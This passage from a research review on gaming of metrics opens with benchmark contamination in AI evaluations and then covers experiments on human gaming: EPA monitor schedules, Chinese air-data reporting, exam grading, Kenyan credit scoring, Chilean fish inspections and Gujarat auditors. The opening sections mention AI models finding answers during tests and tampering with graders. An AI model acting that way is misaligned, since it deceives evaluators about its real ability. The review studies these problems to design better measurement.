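Results from 2026 are mostly negative. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings. An agent based on o4-mini scored 64.6 on older easy tasks and 42.1 on newer easy tasks, but it scored higher on newer medium and hard tasks than on older ones. The benchmark has only 40 tasks, so none of these differences is reliable.

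The best control for difficulty comes from *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), which used human candidates' scores to adjust for differences between Vietnam's 2025 and 2026 national exams. Models did slightly better on the 2025 exams, which had been public for over a year, but across ten subjects the advantage was indistinguishable from zero. The paper warns that this doesn't prove the older exams were absent from the training data.

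*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) also found no sign that a 4-billion-parameter model improved on benchmarks after their release. But such a check can be run too early. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers deliberately put test questions into the initial training data. The resulting advantage almost vanished as training continued on fresh text, but later training on example answers or by reinforcement learning revived it, raising scores by up to 4 points. After reinforcement learning, the advantage also extended to tests that had not leaked. Comparing old and new questions would miss that part of the effect, although some of it may be a real gain in ability.

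*BioStudyBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using only biomedical papers that became public after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tests. Its developers dropped 95 papers because earlier versions were already online. Earlier research had found that models use what they know about older papers even when told to ignore it, so the developers did not rely on that instruction. The test will need new papers once models have later training cutoffs.

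New benchmarks can also soon stop distinguishing the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 benchmarks that looked for saturation, meaning that the top models' scores had bunched together. It found that 42.9 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those over five years old.

### Which remedies work against which problems

Leaked questions, selective reporting and gaming by the model itself all inflate scores, but they respond to different remedies:

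| Cause of the false gain | More test items | Coarser or noisier scores | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to a reused test | Reduce it | Slow it down | Remove it at first |
| Leaked questions | Help only if the new items haven't leaked | No effect | Remove it until they leak too |
| Publishing only the best result | Reduce the luck | Noise can increase the luck | Remove the luck if scoring starts again after the choice |
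| Finding answers during the test | No effect if the answers are available | No effect | Help only while the answers are unavailable |
| Tampering with the grader | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Singh and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy for selective reporting, which is to publish every result and limit the number of private versions.

Leaks can also happen without anyone publishing the test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by which remedies fail against it. Keeping a test private protects only the questions themselves. A model may still have read the documents behind them, such as published case reports used to write a private medical test. It may already have learned the outcome of an event it is asked to predict. Or it may know the pattern of the questions so well that it can answer new ones without the intended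 reasoning. To detect this last problem, they advise changing details such as names and numbers and checking whether the score falls.

The remaining kind of contamination that Angulo and colleagues describe occurs when a model finds answers during the test, as in Cursor's audit of coding runs. This can happen in one run and not the next, so the test's designers can't guarantee in advance that a score will be valid. Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the model, reading the record of each run and reporting these checks with the score. They don't count an instruction to avoid looking for answers as a safeguard, because it relies on the model to comply. None of the 41 documents about AI evaluations that they audited addressed all five kinds of contamination. The two outside coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the audit's detailed counts are less certain.

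## Natural experiments on people: what happened when monitoring changed

Gaming is hard to find in ordinary records because nobody knows what the score would have been without it. A natural experiment can supply that comparison. One occurs when an outside decision changes how officials measure something on some days or in some places but not others, and the people being scored didn't choose the timing. If there was no reason for the thing being measured to change at the same moment, a sudden shift in the figures points to gaming. A second measure that nobody has a motive to game also helps. Satellites provide one for air pollution, which is probably why so much of this research is about air.

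### Cleaner air one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the fine airborne particles of dust and soot. State and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county complies. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter controls on its factories, and it can lose approval for highway projects if it stays above the limits.

Many monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician must fetch and a laboratory must analyse. The EPA estimated in 1993 that this cost about $41,000 a year for a site that ran every day and $21,000 for one that ran every sixth day. The EPA therefore let many sites use the cheaper schedule, and it published the calendar in advance.

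Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the one monitored day in each six-day cycle with the other five. He used readings from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how much the particles in the air weaken the sunlight. The readings covered the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. On average, the air held 1.6 per cent more particles on unmonitored days. Levels were flat across those five days and dipped on the monitored one. They should have been equal on all six, because a six-day cycle puts monitored days equally often on every day of the week, and nothing else is likely to follow the same calendar.

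The gap was much larger, at more than 7 per cent, after a month in which a county's readings had been above the annual limit, then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. There was no gap when readings were far below the limit. A 7 per cent gap could decide whether a county complies. If particles average 14.5 micrograms on monitored days and 15.5 on the others, the true average is about 15.3, but the official average is 14.5.

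Zou also looked for the dip in places where nobody had a reason to cause one. It was absent around sites that measured every day, and around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. The most convincing check used 490 six-day sites that closed. The national calendar continued, so Zou knew on which days each site would have run. The dip was about 2.1 per cent while the sites operated, and it disappeared once they closed. Compared with sites that stayed open, pollution around the closed sites rose on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on other days. It seems that somebody had been reducing pollution on monitored days, not simply moving it to other days.

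Satellite readings can't show who reduced pollution on monitored days. A single factory gains little by cutting its own emissions for a day, since the monitor measures everyone's. Local governments have more to lose from high readings, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that they were about 10 per cent more likely to start on a monitored day, or roughly 100 extra warnings. The warnings do cut traffic slightly, but they count as gaming because their timing depends partly on the monitoring schedule, not just on pollution.

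Local industry probably matters too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants. These plants run at about 60 per cent of capacity, so they can move work between days, unlike coal-fired power stations, which usually run around the clock.

At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and indistinguishable from zero. Zou suggests that doubling the monitoring frequency may be a practical way to reduce gaming. However, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covers 2014 to 2020, reports that pollution at three-day sites was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days. Its result for six-day sites was inconclusive. Of the 173 individual sites with dirtier air on unmonitored days, 31 were in areas that would move from compliance to violation if the gap were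 taken into account.

It's hard to say which study is right about three-day sites. The inspector general's pollution estimates combine satellite and weather data with ground monitor readings, so they might shift slightly depending on which monitors are running. That makes them a less independent check than Zou's satellite measure. The EPA said its own analyses didn't support the inspector general's findings, but it didn't share those analyses.

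The EPA nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar, starting with the one for 2025, as an official from the inspector general's office explains in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). State and local agencies still receive it because they need it to run the monitors. If local governments coordinate the response, as the timing of the warnings suggests, hiding the calendar from everyone else may achieve little.

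### Automatic reporting in Chinese cities

Before 2012, environmental bureaus in Chinese cities collected their own air readings and sent them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which had come to include cleaner air. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, studied the figures for 2001 to 2010. In about half of the cities, they found a suspicious break in the figures at the pollution cut-off for an official "blue-sky day". Such a break casts doubt on figures near the cut-off but doesn't show how inaccurate the others are.

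The government then connected the monitors to a system that reported to it in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found the exact date of the switch for 123 cities with 654 stations. For each station, they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares readings just before and just after a date, allowing for trends, season and weather. Actual pollution should not jump on the day the reporting system changes, so any jump in the readings should come from the reporting. The 654 comparisons are not independent, though, because all the stations in a city switched together.

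When monitoring was automated, reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. That is 35 per cent of the average level after automation, so the earlier reports were roughly a third too low. Reported levels stayed about 24 to 32 per cent higher over the following year, in a comparison with cities that hadn't switched yet.

Greenstone and colleagues give several reasons to think that the jump measures earlier under-reporting and not dirtier air:

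- The stations kept the same PM10 instruments and the same method.
- Satellite readings for the same areas showed no jump, and neither did the readings that US consulates took in five Chinese cities.
- Temperature, rain, humidity and wind did not change abruptly at the switch.
- A valid daily average now needed 20 hours of data instead of 12, but this stricter rule could not by itself produce the jump.
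- Nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent and sulphur dioxide by no significant amount. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had much less to gain by under-reporting the other two.

The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched exactly on their deadline. Officials in other cities could switch early, and might have picked a season when falling pollution would mask the jump. Only 33 of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate showed a clear rise, and under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

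Stoerk (2015) used Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit appears in many kinds of data, to reach a similar conclusion about Beijing. The city's official readings fitted the law poorly until the measurement system changed at the end of 2012, and closely from 2013. The fit of the US Embassy's readings didn't change.

### Who grades the exam

The New York exam scores mentioned earlier, which bunched just above the pass mark, came from the Regents examinations. Pupils must pass these to graduate from high school, and teachers used to grade them at their own schools. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, estimated what honest grading would have produced by fitting a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks. They concluded that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the pass marks.

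The bunching of scores at the pass mark shrank when the state stopped schools from regrading papers that had narrowly failed, and disappeared when it later stopped teachers from grading their own pupils' papers. Pupils' knowledge could hardly have changed at the same times in a way that affected scores only around that mark, so the earlier bunching must have come from the graders. Dee and colleagues found little sign that school ratings or teacher bonuses caused it. Teachers seem mostly to have wanted to help pupils who had nearly passed, so removing the bonuses might not have reduced the bunching much.

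### Monitors that stop before bad days

When a monitor runs every day, polluters can't save their emissions for unmonitored days, but the agency running it can still switch it off. In September 2013, two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge were closed as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, which the EPA blamed on an equipment fault.

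*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests whether the same monitor tended to stop producing data when the authorities expected bad air, but doesn't try to settle what happened that week. Local agencies issue alerts when they forecast high pollution, so the alerts mark the days when they expected bad air. The firehouse monitor normally produced data on 88 per cent of days. That rate fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by about 29 percentage points on the day itself. Because there were only 21 alerts, the researchers moved them to random dates 5,000 times, and found a weekly change as large in 1.4 per cent of those trials.

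They then repeated the test on 1,359 monitors across the country. The typical monitor showed no sign of gaming, but about 12 per cent passed a threshold that 5 per cent would pass by chance. Many of these may therefore be false positives, but there are too many for chance to explain them all. Most were in 14 metropolitan areas, including 23 of the 86 monitors tested around Phoenix, and they were more common in counties violating the federal limits.

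EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a polluted spell. The researchers reply that, if so, the maintenance made the monitors miss the pollution. Weather didn't predict the gaps. Estimates based on nearby monitors indicate that the suspect monitors, unlike the others, missed unusually dirty days.

Such gaps have few consequences under federal rules. A monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings every three months, and the EPA ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. Agencies enter a code to explain each gap, but hardly anyone checks the codes. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimated that the San Francisco Bay Area's agency would submit about 446,000 particle data points over three years, nearly 3,000 of them codes for missing readings. In its 2024 audit of that agency,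 the EPA examined about 20 data points. The inspector general found no improper use of the codes, but with so few checks, that is weak evidence that none occurred.

Agencies also decide where to measure. Mu and colleagues cite satellite-based work by Grainger, Schreiber and Chang (2017) among the evidence that states' choices of site leave high pollution under-represented in their data. Officials can also concentrate their efforts around a fixed site. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) calls this "strategic cleaning" and says that in China it mainly benefits richer, urban residents, because they tend to live near the monitors. The air beside the monitor really is cleaner, so even a perfectly accurate instrument would misrepresent air quality across the city. Fixing this requires readings from more places or from satellites.

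Some states have also resisted newer monitors because they feared higher readings, according to a US Government Accountability Office review described in Carrier Management (2020).

Faster data can also help the polluter. In 2017, Texas gave a company readings from an air monitor every five minutes. According to a news report that the inspector general cites, the company used them to adjust its emissions and lower the pollution that a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma had given one of the company's other plants the same access, but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

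### Making a missing reading expensive

The Acid Rain Program, an EPA scheme in which power plants trade allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, treats gaps very differently. Plants must measure their emissions continuously. If a plant's monitor captures less than 90 per cent of the hours, the EPA fills in the missing ones with the highest value from the previous 720 hours, so the plant has to account for pollution it may never have emitted.

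For example, suppose pollution is 10 on eight days and 20 on two, so the true average is 12. If the operator switches off the monitor on the two bad days and the regulator ignores the missing days, the recorded average is 10. If the regulator fills in the missing days with an accurate estimate, the average is 12 and the operator gains nothing. If the regulator fills them in with a recent high of 25, the average is 13, and the operator would have done better to leave the monitor on.

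The rule is weaker after a clean month. If the recent high is only 12, switching off the monitor on the two bad days gives an average of 10.4, so hiding them is still worthwhile. The rule also penalizes operators whose monitors really do break down. A power company can probably afford reliable equipment, but some public agencies struggle to. The Accountability Office's review mentions one that had to look for used monitor parts on eBay because the manufacturer no longer made them.

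Monitors in the Acid Rain Program captured about 99.4 per cent of the required data between 2015 and 2019. In an interview with Resources for the Future, Zou says the rule creates a very strong incentive not to miss readings. That is plausible, but nobody has compared similar plants with and without the rule, and power plants differ from city monitoring agencies in many other ways.

The rules for city air already include a mild penalty for missing readings. At some sites that fall below the 75 per cent requirement, the EPA can substitute the highest reported values for the missing ones. An agency can skip a quarter of its readings before any penalty applies. Mu and colleagues suggest filling every gap with an estimate from monitors within 20 miles, which would remove the benefit of a shutdown without penalising agencies for genuine faults. The estimates explained 81 per cent of the variation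 in real readings where the two could be compared. But only 39 per cent of the missing readings had a working monitor close enough, so the rest would need a model based on satellite data.

### Frequency, automation and independence

China's reform sent readings to the central government automatically, published them every hour, required more hours of data and let the authorities compare neighbouring stations for inconsistencies. The 35 per cent jump is the combined effect of these changes. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so they do not explain any of it. The most likely cause is that local officials could no longer edit the figures before sending them, but fear of the automatic cross-checks may have contributed.

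The American schedules come closer to isolating the effect of frequency, since three-day and six-day sites used similar filters and were run by the same kind of local agency. But the EPA often assigned more frequent monitoring to more polluted areas, so the sites differed in other ways too. Because of these differences and the conflict between Zou's findings and the inspector general's, the benefit of monitoring every three days instead of every six is uncertain. Daily monitoring does remove the predictable day off, but the agency can still switch the monitor off.

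There is better evidence on independence, meaning that whoever produces the score has no stake in it. New York changed the graders without changing the exam or its timing. China later provided a second case, in which independence weakened while the automatic system stayed in place. From 2016, the central government paid six private companies to run its monitoring stations instead of local officials. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then began giving other contracts to the companies that monitored them. The chance of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent.

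After a city signed a contract for environmental services with the company running its pollution monitors, its reported PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) fell by about 6 per cent, while satellite estimates for the same places didn't change. Fisman and colleagues also compared these cities with others that had hired one of the six monitoring companies, but not the one running their own monitors, to separate the effect of hiring the city's own monitoring company from the effect of buying environmental services.

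Polluters near the stations also became less likely to be penalised for air pollution. Their chance of a penalty fell by 44 per cent relative to polluters farther away, perhaps because officials no longer needed the air around the monitor to be clean. The 6 per cent fall in readings is much smaller than the 35 per cent jump at automation, though the two figures concern different particles and different years. Automation may well have limited how far anyone could push the readings down, but it didn't stop a company from lowering them for a customer.

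## Field experiments on people: disclosure, inspection schedules and auditors

Natural experiments rarely change only one property of a measure, and the places they compare may differ in other ways, as the American monitoring sites did. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign the schedule or rule to real people or firms, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. Experiments in Kenya, Chile and India have randomized the disclosure of a scoring rule, the timing of inspections and the way auditors are paid.

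### Paying people to fake their phone use

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that calculate a credit score from how they use their phones. By one estimate, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan in 2018. Borrowers have a reason to game these scores. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to figure out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day.

For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitates these lenders and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead.

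In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they behaved without incentives. In other weeks, the app offered each person a random amount for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Sometimes it deducted money instead. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments.

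The size of the response shows how costly a behaviour is to fake. The model assumes that moving a behaviour d units from its natural level costs a person ½cd², so each further unit costs more than the one before. Someone paid p per unit will stop where the next unit costs as much as it earns:

Units faked = p / c

If a payment of 1 cent per call produces two extra calls a week, c is 0.5. The estimates for some common behaviours were:

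| Behaviour | Cost c | Extra units a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts sent and received were both easy to fake, presumably because a friend can send some on request. Getting many different people to text is much harder. Patterns were also harder to fake than totals. In the longer list of costs in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), day-to-day variation in texting has a far higher cost than the number of texts. The highest cost is for the share of time spent within half a kilometre of the research centre.

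These rankings are rough, because a text message and a percentage point of someone's time are different units. The estimation method also pushes the cost estimates upwards to avoid overfitting, so the largest ones probably reflect little more than the lack of a clear response to payments. How well a behaviour predicted a person's traits was a poor guide to how hard it was to fake. Average battery level, for example, was among the best predictors of income or intelligence, but people could easily change it.

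Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could fake behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th, so a designer couldn't correct for the faking by subtracting the same amount from every score.

### Giving less weight to signals that are cheap to fake

A standard linear rule predicts some quantity y, such as income, from a behaviour x. It uses a weight w and a constant a, chosen to minimise the error on people's natural behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues instead minimise the error that will remain after people respond to the rule:

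Standard rule: minimise the average of (y − a − wx)²

Robust rule: minimise the average of (y − a − w(x + w/c))²

The extra term w/c is the amount of faking that the weight causes. Since c varies between people, the designer averages over the range of costs found in the experiment.

Suppose that y is the sum of two unrelated signals, texts and calls, each with a variance of 1. Gaming ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to either signal. A weight of 1 leads people to raise their texts by their gaming ability and their calls by an eighth of it, and other weights change these amounts in proportion. The constant removes the average effect of faking, so the expected squared error is:

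(1 − text weight)² + (1 − call weight)² + (text weight² + call weight²/8)²

| Rule | Text weight | Call weight | Error if nobody games | Error once people game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Leave out texts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Robust | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The robust rule does worse than the standard one on the original data but much better in use. It also does better than a rule that leaves out texts, which are easy to fake but still informative. Similarly, in simulations with the Kenyan data, excluding the most easily faked behaviours sometimes made predictions worse.

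The two methods produced different rules for identifying high earners. The standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call made and deducted only 0.11 for each text sent. It had no separate term for texts received, but it deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening.

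### What disclosing the rule cost

In the last stage of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a target trait, such as being a high earner or highly intelligent. They were randomly assigned a standard or a robust rule. Also at random, some knew only the target, while others could see the weights and use a calculator that showed what each behaviour would earn. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that people could read it on a small screen.

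The rules were hard to game when people didn't know the weights, and about 61 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that lowered their payment. When people knew the weights, about 75 per cent went in the direction that raised it, although most of the individual estimates were imprecise.

The researchers measured a rule's error as the typical difference, in dollars, between what it paid people and what their true characteristics would have earned them:

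| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure therefore made the standard rule's error 23 per cent larger. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one increased the error by only 9.3 per cent. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put it at about 8 per cent. The robust rule performed about 11 per cent worse when disclosed than when secret.

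When both rules were disclosed, the robust one had an 11 per cent smaller error. The difference was statistically significant for all targets combined but not for income alone. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income and intelligence, so the rules for predicting them had little accuracy to lose. Other targets, such as how active people were on their phones, were much easier to predict, so the averages combine tasks of very different difficulty.

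Using the cost estimates, the model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rule, close to the actual error. For the standard rule, it predicted $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. The model therefore predicted that the robust rule would nearly halve the error. People may have exploited the standard rule less fully than the model assumes, and the limits on payments may also have kept the errors down.

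### Retraining in simulations

The evidence on periodic retraining comes from simulations, because the field experiment didn't test it. In one simulation, the best predictor is also the easiest behaviour to fake, and half the population can fake ten times as easily as the rest. Björkegren and colleagues chose these conditions to show how much damage gaming can do. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule.

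Retraining on the latest data made the rule alternate between high and low weights on the easily faked behaviour. After a thousand rounds, its error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400, while the robust rule's error was 6.9.

Using the data from all earlier rounds stopped the alternation in a similar simulation from the 2020 version:

| Stage | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|
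| Original standard rule | 3,961 |
| After 1 retraining | 626 |
| After 2 | 8.4 |
| After 3 | 4.4 |
| After 100 | 2.1 |
| After 1,000 | 1.96 |
| Robust rule | 1.94 |

Björkegren and colleagues emphasise that retraining needs more than a thousand announced rules to approach the best result, but nearly all the improvement came in the first three rounds. A more serious problem for a lender is that the first two rules make very bad decisions.

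The robust rule depends on knowing the costs of faking. When the researchers set these costs at twice their true level and ignored links between behaviours, the error rose to 10.8. Retraining once reduced it to 4.4, and retraining again reduced it to 2.5. Even rough cost estimates may therefore be useful for choosing the first rule, which retraining can then correct.

Too many rounds of retraining can also make a rule worse. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retrained rules performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for intelligence eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

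Zrnic and colleagues show that fast updating can benefit both sides, but they assume that the designer refits the rule much faster than people adapt and that people learn to anticipate the refits. The Kenyan simulations assume that people finish responding to each rule before the next one appears and don't consider how their behaviour will affect later rules. These assumptions seem closer to consumer lending. Participants had only a week to respond to each rule, whereas a lender can't learn which loans were good until repayments fall due.

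### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

Chile bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Most customers buy hake at outdoor markets, from groups of vendors who rotate between several markets on fixed days of the week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (*Slippery Fish*, 2022) worked with the national fisheries service to randomise inspections across 106 of these groups during the 2015 ban. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

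Of the 83 groups assigned to inspections, 39 had visits on a regular timetable. For the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random but kept the number of weekly visits the same. They randomised frequency separately, with one visit a week for 49 groups and several for 34. This let them study predictability and frequency one at a time.

If inspectors find no hake, the vendors may have stopped selling it or hidden it better. The researchers therefore sent 29 trained shoppers to try to buy some. The shoppers didn't know which markets were due for inspections, and the inspectors didn't know about the study.

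Inspections reduced illegal hake sales but didn't end them. Visits on a regular timetable became less effective over the month, as vendors moved their sales to days and markets that the inspectors skipped. Unpredictable visits worked better but cost more because inspectors had to be available for longer. Many vendors also stopped displaying the fish but would still sell it from a hidden supply.

Frequent visits were less effective than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit makes the vendor think another visit is more likely, which discourages sales, but also teaches the vendor how inspectors search.

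Suppose that selling hake earns a vendor $15 a day and that inspectors come one day in five. If they always find the fish, the expected fine is $40 a day, so the vendor doesn't sell. After enough visits, the vendor learns to escape nine fines out of ten by spending $2 a day on hiding the fish. The expected cost of selling falls to $6 a day, so the vendor starts selling again. Doubling the visits raises that cost to only $10, and the vendor learns to hide the fish in about half the time.

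In the model's simulations, frequent visits deterred more sales than infrequent ones at first, fewer in the middle of the period and more again in the long run, so the model doesn't predict that frequent inspection must backfire. A one-month experiment can't test the long-run prediction. The inspectors also kept their usual search methods, so the result applies only to measuring more often under a fixed rule. It doesn't show what would happen if inspectors changed where they looked as often as vendors changed where they hid the fish.

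Unpredictable inspections are not always best, however. If an agency has too few inspectors to deter sales everywhere, the model implies that, in the long run, it should concentrate on one market and accept sales in the others.

The experiment also tested a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked consumers to respect the ban. In the 2019 version of *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective inspection scheme. Lower demand makes illegal sales less profitable even when vendors hide their fish from inspectors. The government later expanded the campaign.

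### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing business. Audits often cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, which suggests that auditors invented some of the readings.

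Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. The others received four changes together:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
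- An independent agency repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how accurate the repeat checks showed the readings to be.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new system cut these false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the new system having more honest auditors.

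In a separate survey about six months after the last audit, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Automated monitoring in China had made reported figures more accurate, and the Gujarat experiment shows that more accurate reporting can also reduce pollution.

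The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right. That payment depended on the repeat checks, and without checks an auditor on a flat fee could still save money by inventing readings. The checks covered only a fifth of the readings, so a fairly small amount of accurate data may improve a much larger amount, provided nobody knows in advance which readings the agency will repeat.

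### Larger stakes and longer periods

Randomisation gives good evidence that a change caused the difference between groups in a trial, but not that the effect would be the same with more money or more time. The Kenyan rewards were close to the typical size of a digital loan at the time, about $5, but each rule lasted only a week. Borrowers who face the same rule for months have more time to find and share tricks. The researchers partly allowed for this by asking focus groups for the best ways to fake each behaviour and discussing such methods with participants when they joined.

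In the two-signal example, doubling the reward doubles everyone's faking and raises the standard rule's error from 1.27 to 5.06. The robust rule designed for the smaller reward has an error of 0.87. Redesigning it for the larger reward, with weights of 0.37 on texts and 0.82 on calls, reduces the error to 0.62. This calculation assumes that the cost formula still holds. In Kenya, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, but a large enough prize could make it worth buying software that sends texts automatically, which would lower the cost of faking.

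Loans also differ from the Kenyan rewards because a lender usually either approves or rejects an applicant. The app's payments rose smoothly with the prediction, so almost everyone could gain a little by faking. With a cut-off, as Jagadeesan and colleagues point out, an applicant who falls even slightly short gets nothing, so mainly people just below the cut-off have a reason to fake. A lender might still find the measured costs of faking useful, but the best weights would probably be different.

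The stakes in Gujarat were already large, because the regulator could close a plant, but two years may still be too short to see how plants and auditors adapt. In China, city governments gave other contracts to the companies that monitored them, and a plant in Gujarat could try something similar with an auditor it hadn't chosen.

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, a non-randomised study of American nursing homes, examines inspection schedules where the stakes are higher. Inspectors arrive unannounced, but their visits often follow a predictable cycle. The study finds that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patient survival follows the same pattern. Using a model, the study estimates that unpredictability increases effort as much as inspecting 10 per cent more often. This supports the Chilean result on predictability, but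 it also implies that frequent inspections help, whereas in Chile they backfired. The difference may be because vendors can learn to hide fish more easily than nursing homes can learn to hide poor care, but neither study tests this.

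## Proposed methods for designing metrics that resist gaming

Few proposals for making metrics harder to game have been tested directly, so the case for them rests mostly on argument. Manheim sets out the main strategies and their drawbacks. A metric also has to be cheap, quick, simple, fair and trusted by the people it scores, and most ways of preventing gaming make at least one of these harder to achieve.

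### Keeping the metric secret

Designers can keep a metric secret so that people can't aim at it. Manheim argues that secrecy works when the goal is clear and the designer hides only the measure. Pupils who know the syllabus but not the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus, but they would have little reason to study anything if they didn't even know the subject.

The Kenyan phone experiment gives some support for keeping metrics secret, since disclosing the weights made the standard rule less accurate, but each rule lasted only a week. Manheim expects secrecy to become less effective as people see what earns rewards, so a secret metric works best if the designer uses it once and then replaces it. Secrecy is also less fair, because someone refused a loan under a secret rule can't tell whether the lender made a mistake or what to do differently next time.

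Secrecy can hurt the designer too. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) compare the prediction error of a rule that allows for gaming when people know the rule and when they have to guess it. They call the difference the price of opacity. In the earlier example, a bank wants borrowers with natural credit scores above 600 but sets its cut-off at 650 to allow for gaming. If the bank hides the cut-off and applicants guess that it is 620, nobody has a reason to raise their score past 620. The bank then turns away every qualified applicant whose natural score is below 650.

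*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the worst-case limit on the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher when people remember old rules for longer. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times higher, though typical cases may be much milder.

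### Randomising the weights

A designer can also reveal what the metric includes but choose the weights at random. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a worker who does two tasks and, unlike the employer, knows which is easier. If the pay rates are known and fixed, the worker concentrates on the easier task.

Suppose instead that the employer will toss a coin, and pay $20 a unit for one task and nothing for the other. A worker who produces ten units of one task gets either $200 or nothing, while a worker who produces five of each gets $100 for certain. The average pay is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to do both tasks.

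Random weights make the worker's pay riskier, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better than random weights if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Random weights can do better when the worker only slightly prefers one task. Manheim adds that people may see random rewards as unfair, because equal work can earn different amounts.

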